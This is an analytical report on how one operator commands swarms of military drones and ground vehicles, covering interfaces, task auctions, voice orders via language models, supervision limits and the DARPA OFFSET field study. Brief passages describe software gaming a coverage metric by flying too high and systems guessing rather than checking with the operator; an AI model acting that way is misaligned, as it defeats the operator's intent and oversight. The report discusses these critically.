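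The software then divides the order into four tasks: search the river, watch the near bank, watch the far bank and relay radio messages. It must account for battery life when it assigns the sergeant's six aircraft to these tasks. If an aircraft can fly for 20 minutes and launches five minutes from the river, it has ten minutes there before it must turn back. Two aircraft taking turns can just keep one bank in view, provided a soldier changes each battery instantly. Watching both banks therefore takes four aircraft, which leaves one to search, one to relay and none in reserve. The sergeant may not realise that her short order uses all six aircraft.

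In allocation, the software assigns each task to a vehicle. It rules out vehicles that lack the right sensor or enough battery, then compares the rest by how long they would take or by some other measure. In this example, it might post a ground vehicle on the near bank and free two aircraft.

Conflict checks come next, because tasks that are possible individually may not be possible together. Two aircraft might need the same airspace, or the relay aircraft might have to land while three others still depend on it.

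To execute the plan, the orchestration software breaks each task into commands that a vehicle can already carry out, such as climb to 60 metres, fly to this point, turn the camera and hold. The vehicle follows these commands using its own mapping and steering. Meanwhile, the software tracks progress and reassigns the work of any vehicle that drops out.

The report should answer the sergeant's question, for example with "possible landing 900 metres upstream, far bank steep" and a picture. It should also list any areas the search missed, because "no crossing found" means little if fog hid a third of the river.

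### Four ways to give an order

A play is a named, prepared group behaviour that an operator selects and adjusts. "Watch this bank" could be a play with settings for the stretch of bank, the height and the end time. Engineers have already worked out how to divide the task among the vehicles, and the operator has seen the play in training, so she knows roughly what to expect. But if nobody has prepared a play for finding a crossing, she has to build one from other plays.

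A soldier can also draw an area or a line on a map, which specifies the place precisely but little else. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes a system that lets a user mark regions of interest on a tablet and give each one a priority. Each vehicle continually adjusts its movement so that the time the swarm spends in each region is proportional to that priority. If the far bank has a priority of 60 percent and the near bank 40, the swarm spends 36 minutes of an hour's flying over the far bank and 24 over the near one. No vehicle is assigned a fixed area, so losing one reduces the overall coverage but doesn't leave a gap. The developers expected that the user wouldn't need to supervise the swarm constantly, but they had not yet tested how much mental effort this saved.

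An order that sets a goal with limits describes the result the team should achieve. Sandia National Laboratories' *One-Control Many*, which describes a control system for three to six vehicles, gives the example of ordering the team to get a camera on a target. The alternative is to direct individual movements, such as telling one vehicle to drive ten metres north-east and turn to face south-east.

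A spoken sentence can express any of these. "Run bank watch on the north side" calls a play, and "find a crossing" sets a goal. The second is much harder to interpret.

### Plays in a virtual-reality headset

DARPA's OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme tested plays, which it called "tactics", on large swarms between 2017 and 2021. A DARPA briefing compares the mission to a game in sport and the tactics to plays, each consisting of simpler behaviours that rest on skills. Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman built complete systems, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021).

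Raytheon BBN's early design let users drag and drop plays to assemble them, then try them in a simulator (Defense News, 2018). In the finished system, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023), the team combined plays from a library into a plan before a mission, set their order and ran the plan with simulated vehicles. Once the real vehicles were switched on, the software matched them to the roles in the plan.

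A single operator wearing a virtual-reality headset then gave missions to the swarm, without steering individual drones. Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* compares the view to a strategy game, with every vehicle shown on a miniature three-dimensional map and a red icon flashing wherever one had detected a hazard. At Fort Campbell in November 2021, the operator directed 130 real vehicles and 30 simulated ones that looked the same on the display.

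In one of the most common plays, surveillance of a building, a single order produced five coordinated flights. The operator chose the building and could also choose the vehicles. If the operator didn't choose them, a program called the dispatcher picked the nearest free aircraft with the right equipment, four with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof. Each aircraft climbed to a random height between 25 and 50 metres, planned its own path, descended to inspect its part of the building and flew home. If a battery ran low, another aircraft could take over.

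A valid order sent to suitable vehicles could still stall when the operator started many plays at once. Satellite positions could be off by as much as five metres, so the team spaced vehicles five metres apart in the launch zone, which DARPA had deliberately kept small. Aircraft still blocked one another, and one that couldn't find a clear path had to hover while it searched again, on a battery that lasted only 10 to 20 minutes.

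The vehicles also processed pictures on board and sent back only labels, such as "door" or "hazard". This saved radio capacity but made the operator dependent on the labels. Popular Science warns that such processing can carry a significant risk of error. The experiment was an easy test of this risk, because DARPA had marked doors, bombs and enemies with printed machine-readable tags, which would be missing in a real operation.

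### Sketches, gestures and a play at the operator's feet

Northrop Grumman's system used the same layers of plays and simpler behaviours. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, say they wanted people unfamiliar with robotics software to be able to write plays. The main difference was that the operator gave orders by gesture instead of pointing and clicking.

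*Command and Control of a Large Scale Swarm Using Natural Human Interfaces* (Williamson, Taranta and colleagues, 2023) describes two versions. In the first, the operator draws a symbol on a map with a stylus or mouse. Software matches the symbol to a play and replaces it with an icon, which the operator can click to set the height or the number of vehicles. She can drag the icon elsewhere, scribble over it to delete it, link it to another icon to set their order, or draw a loop round the vehicles she wants. When she selects "Execute Now", a central program breaks the play into simple commands and the vehicles bid for them. The icon is blue while the play runs, then turns green for success or red for failure.

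The second version used an augmented-reality headset, which adds virtual objects to the wearer's view of the real world. An operator on foot could pinch the air in front of a building, see the building turn green and speak the name of a play. She could also draw the play's symbol in the air. The headset had no keyboard, so plays always ran with their default settings. If the drawing missed every virtual object, the software set the play's location to the operator's own position, and one user complained, "Now there's a tactic at my feet."

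The software almost always recognised gestures drawn by the main operators, who had trained it on their own movements, but it often chose the wrong play or none when guests drew them. People who talk with their hands set off commands by accident. Many guests asked for a button instead.

Williamson and colleagues still defend gestures, arguing that real operators would train the software before a mission and that there are too many commands for buttons. The first argument is weak when a soldier who hasn't trained the software has to take over from a wounded operator. The main operators were also researchers on the project, and the roughly 45 guests in two field experiments tried the interfaces only briefly. The experiments are good evidence that trained operators can command a swarm by sketching, but they didn't compare sketching with a plain menu.

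### Dividing the work by auction

When vehicles bid for tasks, a program announces a task and each vehicle replies with a bid, which is an estimate of the time or other resources it would need. The vehicle with the lowest bid gets the task. Each vehicle calculates its own bid because it has the latest data on its position and battery.

| | Task 1: watch near bank | Task 2: watch far bank |
|---|---|---|
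| Drone A | 2 | 3 |
| Drone B | 3 | 7 |

If the program announces task 1 first, A wins it with a bid of 2 minutes and B is left with task 2, for a total of 2 + 7 = 9 minutes. The best division sends A to the far bank (task 2) and B to the near one (task 1), for a total of 3 + 3 = 6 minutes. Both banks are then under observation after three minutes instead of seven.

The same auction produces the better division if it starts with task 2, because A wins that task with a bid of 3 and B takes task 1. The result therefore depends on the order in which the program offers the tasks, which operators are unlikely to think to check.

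A more careful auction adds a price to each task. Task 1 is quicker for both drones, but task 2 would take A only one minute longer and B four minutes longer. B can therefore outbid A for task 1. Once the price of task 1 rises above one minute, task 2 becomes the better choice for A, and the total is 6 minutes whichever task comes first.

Raytheon BBN's dispatcher used the simpler rule of sending the nearest suitable vehicle, which can produce the nine-minute result. The disadvantage is probably small when dozens of similar aircraft start from one launch zone, but it could be larger with six aircraft spread along a river. However, an operator can easily predict what the rule will do.

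She can't so easily predict the best way to divide the tasks between the drones. On her screen, drone A is beside the near bank, yet it flies across the river while B comes from further away to replace it. This looks like a mistake. If she orders A back, B has to take the far bank, and the plan takes nine minutes instead of six. A message on the screen, such as "A to far bank: saves 3 minutes overall", might stop her from giving that order.

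But she may be right to override it. The auction minimised total time, and she may need a camera on the near bank within two and a half minutes because a boat is about to launch. Only A can get there that fast. The bids are also estimates. If B's three minutes left out a headwind and it actually needs eight, the auction's plan takes 11 minutes and the obvious one would have taken 9. She needs to see the bids and what the software was set to minimise to tell a strange but good plan from a bad one.

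### Spoken orders in 2026

Earlier voice interfaces relied on short lists of phrases. Williamson and colleagues, for example, limited their headset's speech recogniser to a dictionary of commands. Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, can accept ordinary sentences, and several developers now use them to translate between the operator and the orchestration software.

The Army Research Laboratory showed technology of this kind in Maryland on 27 August 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, it lets soldiers direct air and ground teams in natural language, interprets the operator's intent and shares information through semantic maps. A semantic map contains labels as well as measurements, so software can connect the words "far bank" to a place. The account, based on an Army statement, gives no figures on how often the software interpreted orders correctly.

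Rheinmetall, a German arms maker, and Breaker, an Australian start-up, demonstrated voice command of drones from a Boxer, a wheeled armoured vehicle. Spider's Web's *Mówi do czołgu, a w niebo leci rój. Tak wygląda nowa wojna*, a Polish report, relays the companies' claim that one crew member directed a swarm through the vehicle's standard headset after less than 30 minutes of training, while carrying on with normal duties. The companies also say they had a working system on a real Boxer within six months of starting. The report leaves out how many drones flew, how complicated the orders were and how many the software got wrong. Half an hour may be enough to learn to talk to the system, but learning to notice when it has misunderstood will probably take longer.

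Scout AI, an American company, makes similar claims for its Fury software. Tampa Free Press' *One Voice, Many Machines* describes a demonstration in which a commander enters a goal, the software builds a plan, and the vehicles start after a person approves it. Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* adds that Fury then redirects vehicles and sequences further actions by itself as the situation changes, with a human operator "in the loop for supervision". In this report's terms, the operator is in the loop for the first plan but at most on the loop for the changes, which could leave little of the approved plan in place.

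### The Pentagon's prize challenge

The US Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced up to $100 million in awards on 13 January for software that turns a commander's voice, text or touch into instructions for vehicles of any make. Companies had until 25 January to enter, and those that fail any of the increasingly difficult rounds are eliminated. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group at the time, wanted commanders to state desired effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language. He also wanted them always to understand what the system was doing and why, which is much harder to achieve.

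The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026) reports that at least two successful submissions included an OpenAI model. Unnamed sources said the model would only translate voice commands into digital instructions and would not operate the swarm or handle targeting. OpenAI called its involvement "cursory", but a diagram in one submission puts the model between the operator and the machines. If the model in that position translates "near bank" as "far bank", every later program will direct the vehicles to watch the wrong side of the river.

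TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* reports that SpaceX and xAI joined the Pentagon's drone swarm contest. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google's submission succeeded, but the company withdrew on 11 February following an internal ethics review.

The competition was supposed to last six months, but ten months after its launch there was still no public result. On 19 November the department announced that the programme was moving forward, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* says evaluators tested the entries live and assessed whether they reduced the operator's workload and could integrate different vehicles. The department plans to publish the results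 once the competition ends. The results would be more useful if they included how often each entry misread an order, because software can reduce workload by guessing instead of checking with the operator.

### What the words leave out

Some orders have more than one reasonable meaning. "Find a crossing and watch both banks" could mean to start watching now or only after a crossing is found. "Hold the boats at the bridge" could mean to send them there or to stop them from leaving. A soldier who has heard the captain's briefing can usually tell which meaning is right, but software can do so only if someone has given it the relevant part of the briefing.

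Other orders are clear but leave out a limit that everyone in the company takes for granted, as the order that didn't mention the village did. If four aircraft circle the chosen landing for an hour, the enemy will work out where the column plans to cross. The sergeant would not have needed to tell a human scout to avoid giving the place away.

Software can also meet a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Suppose the program measures "watching" by the share of the bank in view. The easiest way to score 100 percent is to send one aircraft very high. If its picture is 4,000 pixels wide and covers two kilometres, each pixel spans half a metre and a person seen from above is about one pixel, so nobody could spot a soldier on the bank. Requiring a minimum level of detail would fix this.

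Using language models to interpret spoken orders adds other errors. The speech recogniser may transcribe the sergeant's "fifteen minutes" as "fifty minutes". Even if the transcript is correct, the model may drop a condition, so that "stay off the far bank until the boats have landed" becomes a permanent ban. These errors can be harder to notice than a misread sketch, which puts the wrong icon on the map, because a misread sentence can still produce a complete and plausible order.

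Developers can narrow the range of errors by limiting the model to choosing a play and filling in its settings, and having a conventional program reject impossible values. This check would catch a height of 5,000 metres, but not the wrong bank. Even if the software misreads only 2 percent of orders, the sergeant can expect a wrong one about every 75 minutes if she gives 40 an hour.

### Checking the order before the vehicles move

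The easiest check is a read-back, in which the software states its interpretation of the order and the operator confirms it. Simply repeating her words would expose a mishearing but not a misunderstanding. "Two aircraft on each bank from now until five, one searching upstream" is a useful read-back. If each read-back takes eight seconds, confirming 40 orders an hour takes more than five minutes. The bigger danger is that the operator stops listening after the first thirty correct read-backs.

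A preview shows the plan on the map, with each vehicle's task, route and timing and anything the plan leaves uncovered. It can reveal problems that are hard to spot in a sentence, such as four aircraft circling one landing. Raytheon BBN's Shane Clark, quoted in Unmanned Systems Technology's *Drone Swarm Control Solution Demonstrated in DARPA Field Exercise* (2022), said operators could use the virtual-reality view to test whether a mission was viable. A preview is only as accurate as its simulation. Brown and Adams acknowledge that batteries in their simulator ran down differently from real ones, which was acceptable for studying congestion but might not be for promising the sergeant an unbroken watch.

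Previews also take the most time. At 45 seconds each, 40 previews an hour would take half an hour, so they only make sense for plans that are large or hard to undo.

An operator who can see a plan will also want to change it. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a miniature three-dimensional display on which an operator can move points on a drone's route or take over one drone while the others continue. Six professional pilots tried it in a simulation. The researchers warn of mode error, in which an operator loses track of the system's mode and it behaves differently from what she expects. With a preview, for example, she might move a point believing the plan is still a draft when the drone is already flying it. To make such confusion less likely, the display has two maps and marks a drone under manual control in yellow on both.

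Fixed limits on place and time work even when the operator misses an error. A forbidden area round the village stops a misread order from sending a vehicle there, as long as a separate program enforces it and the language model can't change it. Limits take a few minutes to set up and add almost no time to each order, but operators need to check them against the ground. In one OFFSET experiment, the operator with the augmented-reality headset compared a boundary drawn on the map with the real ditch it was meant to follow. One user of the sketch interface suggested that the software should warn operators before the start if they have forgotten to draw a safe landing zone.

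Limits can also stop a vehicle from doing something that is still needed. If the watch ends at five and the column is late, the aircraft will fly home while the boats are in midstream. A warning ten minutes before the limit expires would give the sergeant time to extend it.

The aircraft can take off and climb while she checks the plan. This uses a little battery but saves a minute if she approves the plan. The boats should stay tied up until she has finished checking.

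## How many vehicles one person can supervise

How many vehicles an operator can supervise depends on neglect time, which is how long each vehicle performs acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long she needs to bring a neglected vehicle back to acceptable performance. If she spends 45 seconds previewing one vehicle's plan, she leaves every other vehicle unattended for that time.

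### The fan-out formula

Fan-out (FO) is the number of vehicles one person can supervise effectively. The usual formula, first proposed for ground robots, uses neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT):

FO = NT / IT + 1

Suppose each vehicle runs for 60 seconds before it needs help, and the help takes 15 seconds. While one vehicle runs, the operator can help four others and return just as the first needs help again. Her fan-out is 60 / 15 + 1 = 5.

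The sergeant at the river has twelve vehicles. If each needs 15 seconds of help at a time, she must help the eleven others before she returns to any one of them, so each vehicle has to run by itself for at least 11 × 15 = 165 seconds. Halving the time she spends helping each vehicle (the interaction time) is as useful as doubling the time each can run by itself (the neglect time). Making the screen clearer can therefore help as much as making the vehicles more autonomous, and it is probably cheaper.

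A fan-out of 5 requires the operator to work every second of the mission. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. An operator who stays under that limit can supervise three vehicles instead of five. For one operator to supervise twelve under the same limit, each vehicle would need to run for about 242 seconds between requests instead of 165.

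The formula also assumes that the operator turns to each vehicle at exactly the right moment and leaves it as soon as it is doing well enough. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, call this a severe limitation, since real operators linger and get distracted. In their experiment, each person working alone had six simulated bomb-detecting robots, which they mostly drove by hand once a bomb was near. On average, they were actively using 3.47 of the six.

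### Adding the time a vehicle waits

Cummings and Mitchell's correction adds waiting time (WT), the time a vehicle spends in trouble before anyone attends to it:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each vehicle can still run unattended for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of the operator's time, an average wait of 15 seconds for her attention cuts the fan-out from 5 vehicles to 3, and a wait of 45 seconds cuts it to 2. A vehicle may wait because the operator is helping another one or hasn't noticed that it needs her.

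Cummings and Mitchell used a simulation in which one person supervised four aircraft attacking air defences. The aircraft flew planned routes by themselves. The operator changed the plans when something unexpected happened, and armed and fired the weapons by hand. Accounting for the time aircraft spent waiting for the operator lowered the predicted number one person could supervise by up to 67 percent. Most of the waiting came from problems the operator hadn't noticed. Even with highly automated software that left the operator only exceptions to handle, the prediction fell by 36 percent.

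The corrected formula is awkward for planning because the wait depends on the number of vehicles, which is what the planner wants to find out. Cummings and Mitchell offer it only as an upper limit. The formula also uses averages, so ten waits of one minute count the same as one wait of ten minutes. That is reasonable for a truck that can stop safely and only loses time by waiting, but not for a vehicle that can't wait. An aircraft low on battery may survive ten short delays and crash during the long one, so its operator needs to know how often a wait will be longer than the aircraft can safely stay in the air.

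### Twelve vehicles and one queue

Suppose each of the sergeant's twelve vehicles needs help every ten minutes on average, for 30 seconds on average. That makes 72 requests and 36 minutes of work an hour, so she is busy 60 percent of the time. Requests sometimes overlap, so some vehicles have to wait. A standard queueing formula gives the average wait as the average length of a request multiplied by the busy share of her time and divided by the idle share. Here that is 30 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 45 seconds before she starts helping a vehicle.

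| Vehicles | Operator busy | Average wait | Requests that wait over two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40% | 20 seconds | 4% |
| 12 | 60% | 45 seconds | 12% |
| 16 | 80% | 2 minutes | 36% |
| 18 | 90% | 4½ minutes | 60% |

Going from twelve vehicles to sixteen increases the operator's work by a third but nearly triples the time vehicles wait for her attention. At twenty vehicles, she would be busy all the time, and the queue would keep growing until the mission ended.

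The last column matters for vehicles that can't wait. With a team of twelve, about nine requests an hour wait more than two minutes, which is too long for an aircraft with only two minutes of battery to spare. With eight vehicles, nearly two an hour still wait that long. In two minutes, a boat with a dead engine in a current of 1 metre per second drifts 120 metres, towards the village if the village lies downstream.

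These figures assume that requests arrive at random, that one person deals with them one at a time in the order they arrive, and that most are short but a few are long. If every request took exactly 30 seconds, the average wait would halve. The figures also assume that vehicles keep producing new requests at the same rate while earlier ones are waiting, which suits aircraft that keep flying while they wait. A truck that stops and waits produces no new requests. If all the vehicles stopped while waiting, the average wait would be about 27 seconds for twelve vehicles and 48 seconds for sixteen.

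Random arrival is the assumption least likely to hold in combat. A jammer, a fog bank or an ambush affects several vehicles at once, so requests arrive in clusters. In the extreme case, all twelve vehicles send requests at the same moment every ten minutes. The sergeant works for six minutes and is then idle for four. The average wait rises from 45 seconds to 165, and the last vehicle waits five and a half minutes. She is still busy 60 percent of the time, so an army that measured only how busy she was would miss the longer waits.

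The supervisor can reduce the harm by helping the boats and aircraft first and letting the trucks wait. If all the vehicles have the same problem and can still receive orders, she may also be able to solve it with one order, such as a play that sends every aircraft home.

### Adding a second operator

Adding a second operator halves each person's workload but shortens waits by much more than half. With sixteen vehicles and two operators who take requests from the same queue, each operator is busy 40 percent of the time, and the average wait drops from two minutes to about six seconds. Giving each operator eight vehicles is less effective, with an average wait of 20 seconds, because one operator can have a queue while the other is idle. But a shared queue requires both operators to know what all sixteen vehicles are doing.

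Whetten and colleagues compared 16 people working alone with 16 pairs, whose members could see each other's orders and exchange messages. The harder version used six bomb-detecting robots and eight mine-clearing ones. People in pairs each controlled over 35 percent fewer robots than people working alone. They also answered 42 percent more questions from a simulated commander and reported 27 percent less time pressure. Three-quarters of the people working alone thought they had been at least somewhat unsuccessful, while nearly 69 percent of those in pairs rated their success as satisfactory or better.

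However, each pair found only about 30 mines, compared with 28 for one person working alone. The researchers think this is because most of the mines lay near the entrances of buildings, and once those were cleared the rest were hard to find. So the experiment shows that adding a second operator gave both people spare attention, but they had little to use it on. Nine of the sixteen pairs were married couples, who may cooperate more easily than two soldiers who have just met.

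Whetten and colleagues conclude that trying to maximise fan-out, the number of vehicles one operator supervises, can be a mistake. An operator with no spare attention looks efficient while everything is going well but has no capacity left to deal with a problem.

### The swarm at Fort Campbell

The best-known claim that one person can supervise a very large team comes from the final field exercise of OFFSET, DARPA's swarm programme, in November 2021. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can supervise 100 robots of different types.

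Raytheon BBN's team worked 20 shifts and recorded usable data on 12 of them. Rain moved four of the 12 to a hotel conference room, where all the vehicles were simulated. The other eight took place in a training town, with real vehicles and usually some simulated ones. Two people took turns in the virtual-reality headset, one for seven of the measured shifts and the other for five. A paper on the team's work calls them swarm commanders, but a colleague told them which plays to run at least some of the time, so "operators" is more accurate.

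The researchers estimated workload, the demand a task places on a person's attention, senses and movement. Each operator wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded how fast and loudly they spoke. A meter on the table recorded noise. Neural networks used these readings to estimate how hard the operator was thinking, listening, speaking and moving. Every five seconds, software weighted the estimates equally and combined them into one score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as having too little to do. About every ten minutes, the operators also rated their own workload from 1 to 7.

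The researchers could not measure visual workload, the fifth part of the score, because an eye tracker didn't fit with the headset. They instead used an average from a computer model of someone supervising a single aircraft.

Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 counted as overload, which is 3.1 percent, or about 31 minutes in 17 hours. (The paper gives 3.2 percent, apparently from dividing by the number of normal scores instead of all scores.) Overload occurred in eight of the twelve shifts. The average score was about 47, and none was low enough to suggest boredom.

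### How many vehicles there were

The paper's vehicle counts are inconsistent. Its main text gives the swarms at this exercise as up to 139 aircraft and 44 ground vehicles, but the largest shift in its appendix had 110 aircraft and 30 ground vehicles. For 14 November, the appendix lists 78 aircraft and 8 ground vehicles, which add up to 86, but gives the total as 93. Popular Science reported 130 real and 30 simulated vehicles, which doesn't match any shift in the appendix.

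Vehicle counts are confusing partly because a vehicle may be counted when it is in the plan, standing in the launch area, or carrying out an order. On 17 November the plan called for 118 real vehicles. The network then failed for most of the first hour and a half, and the team restarted with 81.

| Shift in November 2021 | Operators | Real vehicles | Simulated vehicles | Share of scores showing overload |
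|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 3 p.m. | 1 | 0 | 26 | 9.5% |
| 14th, morning | 1 | 86 or 93 | unclear | 0.5% |
| 16th, morning | 1 | 91 | 30 | 7.7% |
| 17th, midday | 1 | 81 (118 planned) | up to 125 | 6.1% |
| 18th, afternoon | 2 | 140 | 50 | 0% (one operator measured) |

The 16 November shift is the best support for the number in the title. One operator used 103 different vehicles, of which at most 30 were simulated, so at least 73 were real. But this counts every vehicle used at any point in the shift, not the number working at the same time. The biggest swarm was on 18 November, when two operators split the area between them. They had 140 real vehicles and 50 simulated ones, and used 110 of the 190.

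### What overloaded the operators

The number of vehicles explains little of the overload. The highest share of overload in the study, 9.5 percent, came in the hotel conference room with 26 simulated vehicles. Three days later the same operator had more than 80 real vehicles and was overloaded for 0.5 percent of the shift. The comparison is imperfect because the speech sensor was missing at the hotel and the researchers used an average in place of its readings. Still, if the number of vehicles mattered most, overload should have risen when that number tripled.

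The midday shift on 17 November suggests that failing software contributed more to overload than the number of vehicles did. The longest overload of the exercise lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, while the operator was trying to send orders through a failing system to a swarm of 30 simulated vehicles. Half an hour later the software was working, and the same operator had more than 100 simulated vehicles carrying out orders. The operator's workload score rose but mostly stayed in the normal range.

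Then the team launched real aircraft, during a shift with gusts of up to 28 miles per hour, the strongest it had flown in. Aircraft of one older model began to crash. Colleagues asked the operator to order the rest home, but the operator's display was not receiving position data, so for several minutes they could not do it. The requests formed a clustered queue, and the operator could not act on any of them.

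On 16 November, distinguished visitors watched the first 35 minutes. The mission plan used eight plays to launch vehicles, and many of the vehicles blocked one another over the crowded launch area. Operators normally gave vehicles time to clear these blockages on their own. With the visitors watching, the operator stepped in early to get the swarm moving, and 16 percent of the scores in that period showed overload, compared with 5 percent afterwards. The highest score of the exercise, 70, came as the operator tried to work out which vehicles were still stuck and why others were coming back.

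After the visitors had moved on, the operator was overloaded again for 3 minutes and 35 seconds while counting how many vehicles were still active, how many the simulated enemy had disabled and how many needed new batteries.

Choosing vehicles one by one was also hard work. When real and simulated vehicles were running together, the software sometimes assigned either kind to a task. One operator had to pick out simulated aircraft by hand, because launching a real one by mistake could have injured the safety crew, and described feeling "red lined" at such times. On another occasion, the team kept giving orders although the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date, which the operator described as "flying blind."

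### How far to trust the workload scores

The scores contain errors in both directions. Visual workload was always set to an average, so the overall score could not rise when the operator had too much to look at. This is a serious gap for someone watching a hundred vehicles in a headset. The noise meter failed during every shift. Even on the five shifts when it worked for a while, only about a fifth of its readings were usable. The researchers replaced the rest with random values from around the average, which fed into the estimates of both listening and thinking workload.

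Stress raised the scores because it speeds up the heartbeat, and the software partly counted it as physical effort. During the 3-minute-35-second overload, the software rated the operator's physical effort at 63, although the researchers say the operator wasn't moving nearly enough for that. A more realistic value would probably have put most of that period just under the overload threshold.

The operators' own ratings were usually lower than the sensor estimates. At the start of that overload, the operator's answers gave a score of 39, while the sensors gave 61. Ratings are also harder to collect when people are overloaded. When a real spike came the next day, the researchers missed the scheduled question because of the distraction.

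The scores are therefore a better guide to when workload rose and fell than to how close anyone came to a limit. The networks were also trained on data from people supervising one simulated aircraft, so 60 may not be the right threshold for supervising a swarm.

### Can one person supervise 100 vehicles?

Adams and colleagues showed that one person can send about a hundred vehicles out on useful tasks and keep giving orders for hours despite cold rooms, bad weather and repeated equipment failures, which no laboratory simulation could have shown.

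The operator could supervise that many vehicles because they planned their own paths and flew home by themselves when they had finished, and because the operator mostly dealt with groups. If each of 100 vehicles had needed 15 seconds of help in turn, each would have had to run for 99 × 15 seconds, or about 25 minutes, between requests, which is longer than the aircraft's batteries lasted. The eight plays that opened the 16 November shift were eight things to supervise, which is within the range of earlier simulations, in which one person controlled between 1 and 12 aircraft. The workload went up whenever the operator had to deal with single vehicles. The study is therefore better evidence that one person can supervise about eight groups while the software works than that one person can supervise 100 separate vehicles.

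There were also only two operators, who had both helped to develop the system since 2017 and used it for several hours a week. Their performance is a good test of what is possible, but it doesn't reliably show what a tired sergeant could do after a short course.

The enemy consisted of printed tags and radio beacons. It disabled many vehicles, which gave the operators substantial work, but it did not hunt for the launch area, jam the network on purpose or try to deceive anyone. The researchers point out that the vehicles might have made more mistakes, and so added to the operators' workload, if they had needed to recognise real objects instead of tags.

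The study measured the operators' workload but not how well they performed their missions. Adams and colleagues say the operators completed their missions successfully, but they don't report how many targets the swarm found or missed. An operator's workload can be comfortable because the vehicles are doing well or because she has stopped keeping track of them.

### Trials with soldiers

Army trials have mostly used far fewer vehicles, and at least one needed more people than planned. The U.S. Army's *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* describes a July 2024 exercise in which a cavalry platoon used two crewed control vehicles to direct four robotic combat vehicles on reconnaissance and security missions. The platoon found that it needed a third control vehicle, which meant three crewed vehicles for four uncrewed ones. Breaking Defense reported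 a worse ratio from that summer's testing, three control vehicles for every two robots. The Army's figure looks more reliable because it comes from a named unit and exercise.

The Army Research Laboratory simulation, which Oliverio dates to 30 September 2026, had 13 soldiers for three ground vehicles and an aircraft, which is far from one person for a hundred vehicles. An exact ratio would also have to count the small drones, whose number is unknown. Unlike OFFSET, the simulation had a human opponent who could adapt.

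Workload in that simulation was stable according to the soldiers' own reports, but at Fort Campbell such reports sometimes stayed low while the sensors showed overload. The simulation also showed that 13 soldiers were enough for the formation, but not how many it needed. It would be useful to repeat it with chest straps, and with fewer soldiers each time until performance drops.

Demonstrations with small teams fall between these cases. In a British trial in 2025, one operator supervised three vehicles, and in the MOSAIC exploration test, one operator supervised five robots. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reported a DARPA demonstration at Fort Knox with four ground vehicles. An operator received a tip and a satellite picture, then sent the vehicles to search the area. One scouted ahead while the other three waited, and three of the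 four carried drones. The vehicles moved and detected targets by themselves, but a person had to approve any shot.

One order directed four vehicles and possibly three more, which fits the idea of supervising a group. But the demonstration was short and involved only one group and one problem at a time. DARPA planned another with serving soldiers for December 2026. The most informative measurement would be how many times per hour someone had to step in, because those interventions fill the queue.

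Hot, hilly ground can greatly shorten neglect time. GeekWeek's *Wojna przyszłości miała wyglądać inaczej. Test armii USA ujawnił problemy*, a Polish summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the Army's 2026 tests in the Mojave Desert. Drones lost contact behind ridges and had battery problems. Soldiers still had to control flights, deal with faults and restore connections on systems that were supposed to be autonomous. A vehicle that can be left alone for ten minutes on a mild day might need help every three minutes in such heat. If each request takes 30 seconds, six such vehicles would fully occupy an operator.

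### Counting the hidden crew

Soldiers in the Mojave laid wet T-shirts over satellite terminals to stop them overheating. Without these soldiers, the operator might not have controlled any drones, but a claim about how many drones one operator controls would leave them out.

The swarm at Fort Campbell also relied on more people than the one operator wearing the headset. While that person worked, others changed the aircraft's batteries and stood in the field as safety spotters. Someone set up the dispatcher program in another room, and someone walked through the launch area with a radio device to revive vehicles that the simulated enemy had disabled. A team leader gave instructions, and the experimenter who was measuring the operator's workload also passed on their messages. The team had written the mission plan in advance, and before each shift it set out and prepared every vehicle, often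 with the off-duty operator's help. Adams and colleagues don't say how many people were involved in total, so readers can't work out the true ratio of people to vehicles from the paper.

In Ukraine, it often takes several people to operate one drone. In July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, estimated that a single strike by a first-person-view drone involves three to six people. Only one of them, the pilot, flies the drone, steering by the view from its camera. One reconnaissance crew took eight people into no-man's-land in 2022 even though its drone counted as autonomous, so better software does not necessarily make crews smaller.

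An army that builds a permanent unit has to count everyone in it. The U.S. Army's *Human-Machine Integration* describes an experimental infantry platoon for air and ground robots, with 18 soldiers and leaders. The Army considered this the smallest platoon likely to be effective.

A fair ratio of vehicles to people would divide the vehicles' hours of useful work by all the hours people spend making that work possible. Those people include the operator, the safety staff, and those who launch, load, recover and repair the vehicles or study their pictures. Someone who spends a quarter of her day on this work counts as a quarter of a person. Time that a vehicle spends broken, charging or waiting for help doesn't count as useful work.

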